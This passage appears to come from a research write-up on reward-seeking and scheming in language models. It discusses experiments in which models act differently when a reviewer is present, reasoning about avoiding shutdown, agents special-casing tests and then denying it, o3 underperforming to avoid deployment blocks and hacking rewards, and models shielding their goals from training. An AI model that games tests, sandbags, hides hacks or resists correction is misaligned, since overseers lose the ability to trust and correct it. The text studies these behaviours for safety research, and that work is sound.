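As the researchers point out, a large flip doesn't prove scheming. When they repeated the Sales experiment on another model, Qwen3.8-27B, one run reached a nearly complete flip even though the model mostly reasoned that it should follow the policy. They therefore also rely on classifying the reasoning into four categories, none of which is pursuing reward: following the policy, avoiding shutdown for selfish reasons, avoiding shutdown to keep helping users, and other.

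A within-episode reward seeker could show the same flip. Let s be its estimate of the chance that complying in this session will earn a reward of 1, and let h be the value it places on helping the current user, in the same units. It complies if

s > h

Every rewarded session in its training had a reviewer, so it might put s at 0.9 when a reviewer is present and 0.01 when there is none. If h is 0.1, it pushes the Pro plan in front of a reviewer and recommends the Free plan otherwise. Its flip is 1, even though it hasn't considered future visitors.

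Without the small motive to help the user (h = 0), the model would comply in both kinds of session, because a 1% chance of reward is better than none. A model that wanted nothing except reward would show the flip only if it thought that helping the user earned reward in unmonitored sessions.

For these models, the chain of thought is decent evidence against the reward explanation, because the models wrote at length about future users and had little need to if they only wanted a high score. The evidence is weaker than it could be, because the researchers did not check their classifiers against human labels, and they chose the wording of the users' requests partly because it produced the largest share of this kind of reasoning.

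A modified Sales task could test the two explanations. In the original task, complying with the policy both earned the reward and protected the deployment, so the two motives led to the same choice. In the modified task, the developers would truthfully tell the model that it will be rewarded in this session for recommending the Free plan, but a reviewer could still halt its deployment afterwards for breaking the policy. A within-episode reward seeker would recommend the Free plan, while a model that wanted to keep helping future visitors would give up the reward and recommend the Pro plan.

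### How likely each kind of reward seeker is

No experiment has established how often reward seekers care about later episodes. In 2026, one author on the forum LessWrong gave their own tentative odds for near-future models that pursue reward for its own sake: 55% for within-episode reward seekers, 25% for beyond-episode reward seekers that protect their goals from training, and 20% for beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. The odds don't cover how likely a model is to be a reward seeker, or to be an influence seeker or some other kind of schemer.

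OpenAI's confessions show why some beyond-episode reward seekers would protect their goals. An agent might special-case a test, then deny it in a confession so that developers won't fix the test. It would lose reward for the denial, and training would weaken whatever led to it, so the agent may end up caring only about the current episode. An agent that understands this may instead confess for now, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can collect more reward later.

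The argument for expecting within-episode reward seekers depends largely on this kind of pressure. That pressure should grow if developers train many copies of a model on a shared codebase and reward each copy for its own part, because a copy that stops to help the others loses reward. Thinking about later episodes also uses reasoning that rarely improves the current score. The two goals are so similar that a small change in what the model counts as itself could turn one into the other. This makes it easier for training to replace the broader goal than to teach the model to protect it. The author also doubts that near-future models will protect their goals well.

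However, models may start out with the broader goal. Most writing about AI treats a model as a single entity with a name, and developers train it to have a consistent character across conversations. A model that learns to want reward may therefore want it for everything that shares its name or weights. Current training episodes seldom affect one another, so this goal may barely reduce the reward a model earns, and it could survive training even if the model does nothing to protect it. Developers' choices could also favour it, because a model that wants to reach deployment has a reason to pass inspection, while a within-episode reward seeker doesn't. A within-episode reward seeker could also drift towards the broader goal after release, for example through notes that one copy leaves for another.

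Beyond-episode reward seekers that protect their goals are a problem for the separating test. Whenever such a model believes it is in training, it may leave a hack undisguised, or confess to it, because hiding the hack would reduce its reward and make training more likely to change its goal. It would then look just like a within-episode reward seeker. Developers would have a better chance of exposing it in situations where it believed training could no longer change it, but it could also do the most damage there.

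### What kind of model o3 was

According to Schoen, a common reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training was that the model sought only reward within the current episode, and that the results were therefore less worrying. Schoen thinks the evidence doesn't show what kind of model it was.

The experiments on the o3 checkpoints leave open whether a model hides for reward in this episode or for a later goal, because neither the toy environment nor the contrastive-belief study by Højmark and colleagues gave a checkpoint the chance to give up reward now for something after the episode. The released o3 came closer to making that trade when it underperformed to avoid having its deployment blocked, but it had already been through safety training, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the earlier checkpoints' goals.

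Schoen also doubts that real models will fit neatly into one category, and wants developers to prepare for being unable to tell which kind of model they have. They would need safeguards that work whichever kind it is, or training that pushes a model with mixed motives towards a kind they know how to detect.

The commenter who had likened the toy experiment to an honest test still counted crude, visible hacks as evidence against a coherent schemer or influence seeker. The commenter argued that methods such as inoculation prompting could remove the hacks mostly for the right reasons, so a schemer that hacked openly would risk its real goal for a trivial reward. Schoen countered that o3's safety training had partly taught it to recognise which environments were traps, and that the released model still hacked rewards in real use. If a schemer expected training to be that superficial, it could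 hack crudely with little risk to its real goal. The commenter's argument is strongest for a model that plans consistently and expects developers to act on what they see, but o3's reasoning at that stage was often too convoluted to show whether it did either.
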